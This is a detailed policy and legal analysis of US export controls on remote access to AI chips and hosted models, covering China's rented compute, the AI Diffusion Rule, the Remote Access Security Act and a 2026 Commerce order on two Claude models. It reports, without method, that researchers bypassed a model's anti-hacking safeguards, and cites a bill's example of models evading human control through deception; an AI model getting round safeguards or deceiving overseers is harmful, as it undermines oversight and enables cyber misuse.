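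Nobody has published a reliable total. The best attempt to compile one from individual sources is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. A B200 counts as about 2.5, so Tencent's Japanese deal covers roughly 37,500 H100-equivalents.

| Source of China's AI computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
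|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk estimated the number of rented chips by assigning a range to each known or suspected cluster, adding a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and running a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges. The largest uncertainty was a cluster for ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, produced almost the same overall total of 2.8 million. That agreement supports the total but is only weak evidence for the rented share, since an error in the rented estimate could cancel out an error in the smuggling estimate.

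*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) sets upper and lower bounds instead. King began with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that do not rent out chips, and the capacity that leading American AI developers use, which left about 9 million. This is a ceiling on rentals by all customers, so it is not a realistic estimate of China's share. The lower bound of 670,000 comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it. The two studies are not fully independent because both rely on press reports about some of the same companies.

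The percentages in policy debates are even less certain. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that 670,000 rented H100-equivalents would raise China's computing power by about 60 per cent. This implies China has about 1.1 million of its own. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million, which would reduce the increase to 37 per cent.

ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is hard to reconcile with the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance. During training, the chips mainly need fast connections to one another, so a delay of a fraction of a second in sending progress reports to engineers in Beijing matters little.

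The estimates would be much better if cloud providers disclosed their Chinese customers' usage. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their capacity served companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The identification rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have let officials learn of many rentals from American companies, but it would not have covered a Malaysian company that bought its own chips and resold no American service.

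### The AI Diffusion Rule and closed model weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS tried to control both rented chips and the models customers trained on them. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere and created ECCN 4E091, the first control-list entry for AI model weights.

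The entry covered closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the controlled "parameters" included any value learned during training. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. For example, if somebody had published a model that would take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations than that would have become exempt.

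Sending controlled weights abroad required a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 favoured countries and territories, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan. BIS would normally have refused licences for other recipients. Singapore was not on the list, so a Singapore company would have faced refusal even without a Chinese parent.

The rule also claimed jurisdiction over closed models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled chips outside the United States. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn concluded that this would cover nearly every closed model above the threshold, and doubted that all foreign developers would know about the claim or obey it.

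BIS dealt with rental partly by requiring promises from chip owners. According to the copy of the amendments in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), buyers in the favoured countries could receive chips without an individual licence only if they certified that they would not rent them out to train controlled models for companies from elsewhere. Data centres in other countries could apply for approved status on similar terms. They could let an outside customer adapt an existing controlled model only if the extra training used no more than 25 per cent of the operations in the original run.

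For American data centres, BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that requires a company to ask questions. A provider that helped a company from outside the favoured group to train a controlled model had to ask whether the customer meant to take the model abroad. If so, the provider had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored an unlicensed export risked liability for aiding it. The red flag changed the position in BIS's 2009 opinion, which had said that neither the provider nor a foreign customer was the exporter of the customer's work.

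The Singapore company's 60-day booking of 50,000 chips would have provided about 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just reaching the threshold. Under the rule, the company could have trained the model in Virginia but would have needed a licence to download the weights to Singapore.

It could still have sent prompts to somebody else's controlled model. The conditions for approved data centres state that API access to AI models and the rental of chips to run finished models "are not prohibited". They would be prohibited only if the United States put equivalent restrictions on computers at home. The licence requirement for weights applied only to exports, reexports and transfers, so it did not cover answers from a hosted model.

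BIS worried that someone might use an interface to steal the weights. Approved data centres had to limit how much data could leave through each interface that gave access to controlled weights, even indirectly. If the limit was high enough for the weights to leak out within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, reviewed API. A one-terabyte weights file would leak out in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second. An API that returned only answers was one way to keep the model on the server.

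### The guidance of 13 May 2025

Most of the rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for the time being, but BIS did not enforce it.

On the same day, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned companies about training AI models for parties with headquarters in China, Macau or other D:5 countries. It describes three situations that may require a licence:

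- A company supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train a model for such a party.
- A cloud provider already has the chips, and their end use or end user changes to training for such a party. BIS may treat this as an in-country transfer.
- A US person supports such training, for example by working on it under contract.

In each situation, the statement applied only if the company also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It therefore did not affect most commercial rental. A Malaysian data-centre company could train a shopping assistant for ByteDance, but it might need a licence if it knew that the finished model was for a Chinese military-intelligence unit.

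For remote use, the most important part of the statement is its treatment of chips already in a data centre. BIS may regard a new use of these chips as a transfer, and therefore as covered by the existing statute, even though the chips do not move. All three situations in the statement concern training, so it does not address prompts to a finished model.

BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these military uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. Data centre operators that depend on American chips might fear being listed more than a fine. In separate guidance on chip smuggling, BIS told sellers to be suspicious of customers with no history of receiving advanced chips.

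### The two versions of the Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress wanted to give BIS explicit power over rental. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may control under the 2018 statute. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler of New York introduced a new version, H.R. 2683, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

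The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under American jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's location. The access must be at least negligent, although the bill keeps the existing standard of intent for criminal cases. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The Secretary can base that finding on a forecast, and must inform two congressional committees about planned regulations but does not need their approval.

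Four senators from both parties introduced a narrower bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. The table compares the House bill with the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including companies with an ultimate parent there |
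| User's location | Anywhere away from the item | Outside the United States and away from the item |
| Type of service | Any network connection | IaaS |
| Risk from use of the item | "Could pose a serious risk" | "Has demonstrated a serious risk" through the use of software |
| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The Senate bill's examples of serious risk include training a model that makes biological weapons much easier to build, automates cyberattacks or evades human control through deception. But the words "has demonstrated" make it harder for the Secretary to act before the first such case. The Secretary might argue that earlier misuse of the same type of chip is enough, since the finding concerns the item and not the particular customer.

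The text the House voted on covers remote access by any foreign person, including a British bank or a Canadian university, if the Secretary makes the required finding. In the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said that remote access meant access by persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which describes the Senate bill.

### Whether either bill covers a prompt

Suppose the Singapore company sends a prompt to a closed model on a server in Virginia. Under the House bill, the company is a foreign person using a network from another place. The chips and the unpublished model are subject to the EAR, even if the model has no entry on the control list. The remaining question is whether a user who receives only an answer has "access" to the model.

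The provider could argue that the company has access to a service and only the provider has access to the model. The 2024 text before the US Congress would have weakened this argument, because it referred to access "to use the functions of the item". The current House bill omits that phrase, but it requires a finding about "the use of the item" and mentions the internet as well as cloud computing. The broader reading, that the company also has access to the model, is therefore still the better one. Baker McKenzie and IAPS both read the bill as covering SaaS, which would include hosted models.

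The Senate bill does not cover the prompt, because the bill applies only to IaaS as NIST defines it, and a hosted model is SaaS. The company's Chinese parent does make it a "foreign person of concern", and the chips in Virginia are on the control list.

| Remote use | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| The Singapore company rents AI chips in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| The company trains a model on a managed platform | Yes | Probably not |
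| The company sends prompts to a hosted model | Probably | No |
| An Indian company with no Chinese ties sends the same prompts | Probably | No |
| A Chinese engineer on a work visa in Texas logs in to rented chips in Virginia | Yes | No, because the engineer is in the United States |

A "yes" means only that BIS could regulate the use. The Secretary would first have to make the finding on risk, and BIS would have to issue a rule.

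IAPS objects to the Senate bill mainly because it leaves out managed platforms. A Chinese developer that may not rent bare chips could train the same model through a service whose provider manages the machines. IAPS would add platform as a service to the definition, along with any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. It would still limit the bill to items on the control list, so that BIS did not gain power over ordinary business software. This would fix the training problem, but "operate" is loose enough for BIS to argue that a customer operates a hosted model by prompting it, which would bring much of SaaS back into the bill. If Congress wants to control access to models, it would do better to follow IAPS's other suggestion and set explicit limits on what BIS may do.

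### The arguments over the bill

Supporters mainly argue that the rules should be consistent. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that a company that cannot buy a chip should not be able to rent it. A statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) quotes Senator Ron Wyden making the same point about evading export bans over the internet. The comparison between renting and buying works well for training, because the customer keeps the finished model, but less well for other uses. For example, a rented chip cannot guide a weapon on a battlefield without a network connection.

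Tan reports two further arguments for controlling rental. The first is that American developers might lose customers to Chinese rivals that trained their models on American chips. The second is that controls would give Washington more bargaining power, since Chinese companies have less reason to care about a chip licence when they can rent better chips. For example, King writes that as of May 2026, export licences reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, but there was no limit on how many of the more advanced Blackwells it could rent.

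Opponents reply that Washington can use this leverage only once and should save it. China answered a 2025 expansion of export controls with restrictions on rare earths and could do so again. This is a good argument against an early ban but a weaker one against the bill, which would give BIS the power without requiring the agency to use it.

Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* warns of significant disruption for cloud companies, which have built their compliance systems on the understanding that computing power is not an export. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years, so a ban could leave data centres with expensive chips and no one to rent them. Providers would also have to pay for customer checks, and customers could evade some of those checks by using shell companies or splitting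 one training run among several data centres.

Some foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks. Tan acknowledges that China has few chips to export now, so the risk is larger in the 2030s than in 2026. Nvidia argues that access to American computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. The evidence for this so far is mixed, since the Chinese government has pressed its companies to adopt domestic chips even while rental was legal.

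Leaving rental open may also help American intelligence. American surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, so agencies may learn about Chinese AI from how Chinese customers use rented chips. But this benefit comes mainly from American providers. If Chinese companies rent from Malaysian or Indonesian providers, the United States may supply the chips and learn little about how they are used.

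A rival proposal avoids most of these burdens by requiring much less. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting could help an honest provider that is worried about a customer, but it would reveal little about providers that prefer not to look for misuse.

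### The end of the Congress

Freshfields reported on 30 July 2026 that the Senate had not yet voted on RASA, and suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. It does not appear to have become law by early December. On 16 November, Commerce used its existing powers to issue its own rule against remote access by Chinese AI companies. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

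The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless both chambers pass the same text by then, either alone or as part of another bill, RASA will lapse, as its predecessor did two years earlier. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it, and the House would have to pass it again.

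## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

While the Remote Access Security Act (RASA) waited in the Senate, the Commerce Department used its existing powers to restrict access to two AI models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and ordinary customers did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. The order could restrict those customers only if answering a foreign person's prompt is an export, but BIS had told cloud companies since 2009 that remote use is not an export.

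### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, for general use, had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

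The letter from Commerce, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Its main sentence required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in a later letter, and violations carried criminal and civil penalties, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a news item reposted by Heal Security.

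The sentence contains a test of place and a test of nationality. The nationality test applies to a Canadian on a work visa in Ohio, who is a foreign person. It doesn't apply to an American on holiday in Paris, but the place test might, because Paris is a destination outside the United States.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the models. Two colleagues in the same Ohio office can share a network address but hold different passports, and the one with a foreign passport might have a green card and so not count as a foreign person. Anthropic might also never deal directly with its business customers' staff and users. The customer checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 would not have solved the problem, because they treated anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person.

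Anthropic also had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and left its other models running.

The order on foreign nationals therefore cut off Americans' access to the models too. It also cut off the British government's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

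### What set off the order

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was and what happened before the letter arrived.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's account, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass. The administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. He said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

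Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter. Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld, who saw a copy, wrote that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through diversion.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed the report it believed had prompted the order and concluded that other public models could produce the same results. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so a general standard of recalling models over one narrow failure would stop nearly all new releases. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before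 its release and had approved it.

After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic repeated its conclusion and named eight models that it said could match the most serious result in the report. Anthropic's claim is more specific than anything in Sacks's account as Rozenshtein describes it, but it comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale. It also does not fully address the government's worry, because even if the reported results were harmless, officials could reasonably ask whether the same weakness might expose the underlying model's much stronger hacking abilities. Anthropic said that the weakness had not exposed those abilities.

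The head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision at a House committee hearing in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A member asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Pressed on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

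Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist, which Anthropic was fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government soon asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That makes it harder to explain the concern about new models as hostility to Anthropic alone, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

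### The exemption and the restoration

Commerce loosened the order on 26 June. In a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client note, points out that the letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5.

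Anthropic described the approved customers as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An American organisation is not a foreign person, so the exemption mattered mainly for the foreign nationals on its staff. It also allowed Anthropic to restore a whole organisation's access without checking each user's nationality.

Commerce released Mythos 5 before Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a short list of known users, whereas anyone could open an account for Fable 5 and try to get round its protections. Commerce was deciding which customers it trusted with the model, much as it does when it reviews who will receive a chip.

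A third letter, dated 30 June, 18 days after the first, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked closely with the government "to address the risks" (Asokan, 2026, *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users worldwide on 1 July. It restored Mythos 5 to the approved American organisations first, and said it was still working with the government on access for its other domestic and international partners.

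In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter included no criteria for deciding whether either had happened, and it did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

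Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. For future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the government early access for testing, along with staff and computing power.

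Lutnick said in a public post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for models. But the government had in effect required permission for Fable 5 three days after its launch.

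### Licensing by private letter

BIS normally adds licence requirements by publishing a rule. It can instead use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that certain transactions need a licence, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often preceded a public rule.

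In those cases nobody doubted that shipping a chip to China was an export, and the letter only had to require a licence for it. The Anthropic letter required a licence for exports of two models, but it could not by itself make every use of the models an export, because whether a use is an export depends on the statute and the regulations.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a former Commerce adviser, concluded that the letter was so badly drafted that "it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. On this reading, Anthropic could have complied by keeping the weights inside the United States and away from foreign employees, while answering prompts from Singapore.

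Mayer Brown read the letter as treating API access as a "release" of the model. Lutnick's second letter suggests that Commerce meant this. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes the passage in which he wrote that safeguards were in place "to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5. But Commerce's intention does not settle whether it had the power to treat access this way. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and had about 90 minutes to decide, so it had little reason to risk relying on the narrower reading.

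A private letter also avoids some of the usual checks. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval and that this one had not gone through interagency review.

Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching a military-intelligence user or use in certain countries. Both provisions deal with exports, so relying on either still requires identifying something that Anthropic exported.

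### The weights, the running model and the answers

Rozenshtein separates three things that an export control on a hosted model might cover. They fit the regulations very differently.

| Object of control | Who receives it in ordinary use | What the export would be | Fit with the EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anthropic's own staff and the operators of its servers, if anyone | Sending the file abroad, or giving a foreign employee access to its contents | Good |
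| The running model | Nobody; users send prompts to it | The use itself | Poor |
| The answers | The user | Sending an answer that contains controlled technology | Good for a few answers, poor for most |

Commerce's position is strongest on the weights. If Anthropic copied the weights of Fable 5 to a server in London, it would be sending an item out of the country, and an interim control could plausibly require a licence. ECCN 4E091, though unenforced, is a precedent because it classified weights as technology.

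Foreign employees in the United States are a slightly harder case. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that direct access to the weights is probably a release of technology. One could object that people do not read a weights file and a computer runs it much as it runs object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. Classifying weights as technology is a reasonable answer to that objection, but no court has considered the point.

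However, a control on the weights would have done little to address the government's stated concern. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the control would mainly have affected Anthropic employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein warns that they might include researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

### Using the running model

The shutdown was legally necessary only if the order covered people who merely sent prompts. The arguments differ slightly for users abroad and foreigners in the United States.

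Suppose the Singapore company with a Chinese parent sends a prompt to Fable 5. BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud storefronts suggests that this would not be an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies widely rely on that opinion and the two earlier cloud opinions.

Commerce can correctly reply that the opinions are not binding, that they concerned ordinary software, and that an agency may change its mind. But agencies are normally expected to acknowledge and explain a reversal, especially when an industry has relied on the earlier view. Neither Mayer Brown nor the Harvard Law Review essay reports that Commerce's letter mentioned the opinions. If it did not, a letter to one company would be a weak way to overturn them.

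If the Chinese engineer in the Texas laboratory sends the same prompt, nothing leaves the country, so Commerce would need to show a release. The answer reveals nothing directly about the model's weights, design or code, and potential access to them is not enough to count as a release. Even running a compiled program in the laboratory is not a deemed export, though such a program contains far more of the original than an answer does.

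Commerce's best response is probably to point to distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, access might amount to a slow transfer of Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people can also work out source code from object code, yet the EAR still do not treat access to object code as a release.

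The comparison is useful but inexact. Somebody who reverse-engineers a program tries to recover its code, but distilling a model means training a different one to behave similarly, without ever obtaining the original weights. This makes it harder to call distillation a release of Fable 5. Commerce may instead be able to argue that a large collection of answers is information for developing another model. No court has tested that argument, and it would fit an account that sends millions of systematic queries much better than a British lawyer asking for a contract summary.

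Opponents of the order also point to RASA, arguing that the House would hardly have needed to pass a bill giving BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both draw this inference. The bill is fair evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, but courts are wary of interpreting an old statute through a bill that Congress has not enacted, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. The opinions and the definition of release are better grounds for concluding that BIS lacked this power.

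The exclusion for published software is weaker still. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a plausible out" for Anthropic, since the EAR exclude software that a company has distributed widely. But Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 without giving out copies of it. The main argument that no export took place is that users never received the model, and if that is true, Anthropic can hardly claim to have published it.

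The word "models" in the EAR's definition of "technology" also gives Commerce little support. Mayer Brown traces the word to at least 1996, well before AI models of this kind existed. In the firm's view, the order would be the first time Commerce had controlled an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code.

Taken together, the case against treating each prompt as an export of the model is strong under the existing regulations.

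### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein suggests that export controls could apply even if the model is not revealed, because an answer may itself contain controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave the Singapore company manufacturing instructions for a controlled turbine blade, the company would receive them much as if an engineer at Anthropic had emailed them. The same could be true of answers that help to build or use controlled equipment and software for cyberattacks.

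This argument is much better than the claim that a prompt exports the model, because something identifiable reaches the user. It also fits the government's concern about what Fable 5 might produce. In Mayer Brown's similarly narrow reading of the order, BIS wanted to deal with the models' offensive outputs, not to claim power over AI models in general.

The letter does not fit the argument well, however. Lutnick named the two models and required a licence for them. He did not mention individual answers and, as Mayer Brown observed, did not identify any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. A contract summary or a recipe contains no controlled technology, and an answer that only repeats a published textbook is generally outside the EAR. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a user has at most potential access to answers the model has not yet written, which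 is not a release.

To defend a ban on every foreign user, Commerce would therefore have to argue that it could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein calls this a prophylactic ground and notes that it depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which is disputed. A total ban is hard to justify if the filters stopped nearly all dangerous answers, but less so if people could easily get past them.

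The theory would also make every company with a capable model and foreign customers, not just Anthropic, worry about what its model writes. If an answer can be an export, a provider needs a licence for an answer containing controlled technology whenever the control list requires one for the user's country. BIS could impose civil penalties without first sending a letter or proving that the provider knew. A court might hesitate to adopt a theory with such broad effects on the basis of one private letter, though those effects are not a reason to think the theory wrong.

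### A worldwide ban based on a risk in a few countries

Even if access were an export, Commerce would still have to justify applying the order to all foreign nationals. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also applied to a Canadian programmer, a British government evaluator and a French employee in Anthropic's offices.

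Mayer Brown thought that BIS had a factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk, given what was publicly known about the models' hacking abilities. But the firm called it "without precedent" to use that finding to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Commerce could defend the breadth by pointing out that the rule covers diversion. A Chinese intelligence service would be unlikely to open an account in its own name. It might buy an employee's login in Toronto or use a front company in Singapore, as customers in Iran used companies in Turkey and Malaysia to obtain SAP's software. A ban on users in China alone would miss both methods.

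The risk of diversion explains why a licence requirement might need to cover third countries, but it is hard to justify covering every country and every foreign employee on that basis. Section 744.22(b) refers to specific exports, and an order covering all exports of an item is hard to call specific, unless the word means only that BIS must specify the item. The country limit provides one of the best objections to the order as written, but it would not have protected the Singapore company if Commerce had written a narrower letter aimed at customers with Chinese parent companies.

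The power to impose interim controls fits a worldwide order better, since it concerns a technology and does not depend on military-intelligence users in particular countries, but it raises a procedural difficulty. In a letter of 18 June, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review, which strengthens the objection, but he also said that none was required. Commerce could argue that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for the normal process.

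Commerce had more conventional ways to control the models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features that concern it and place models that have them in ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. All developers would then know which models need a licence, though the listing wouldn't settle whether prompting a model counts as exporting it.

The Harvard Law Review essay also considers an executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology and finds it a poor fit because the President designed it for imports.

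### The lawsuit that ended without an answer

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Anthropic was not a party to the case. Legion's product depended on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block while the case went on.

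Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no export classification covers access to AI models in the cloud, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported. The absence of a classification does not prove that the order was invalid, because an is-informed letter can impose a licence requirement on an item that has no entry of its own. The stronger claim was that no item had been exported.

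The court would probably have had to address that claim and decide whether Anthropic sent anything out of the country when it answered a prompt from Canada. Legion's developers were in Canada, so the judge could not have avoided the issue by ruling only on foreigners inside the United States.

According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The case ended without a ruling on whether prompts are exports. If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that with the order gone, there was nothing left to decide. Legion might have replied that Commerce had expressly kept the right to impose the requirement again.

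### Congress and the next releases

The four House members had asked Commerce twelve questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They asked who had evaluated the model, whether rival models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and whether other developers had received similar letters. They also asked whether Commerce had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem, the main point on which Sacks's and Anthropic's accounts conflict.

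Kessler addressed some of this at the July hearing, when he said the government assesses frontier models itself and that he expected it to develop more rules on their release. For the time being, he referred developers to the executive order of 2 June. Under that order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners who may use it early. The order also gave officials 60 days, until August, to design a classified process for testing which models count as "covered frontier models".

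OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June followed this pattern. The company showed the government what the model could do before releasing it. At the government's request, it then released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and called the restriction short-term. The government did not need to impose a licence requirement, and the question of whether a prompt is an export did not arise.

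At the hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the scheme was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that doubts whether those tools lawfully cover a hosted model could find out only by risking criminal penalties or a shutdown like Anthropic's.

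## The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

The June order depended on treating the answer to a prompt as an export. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of rented AI chips without treating rental as an export. It applies the licence requirement to the chips themselves, when somebody ships them to a data centre or later changes their use.

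### A licence for the chips

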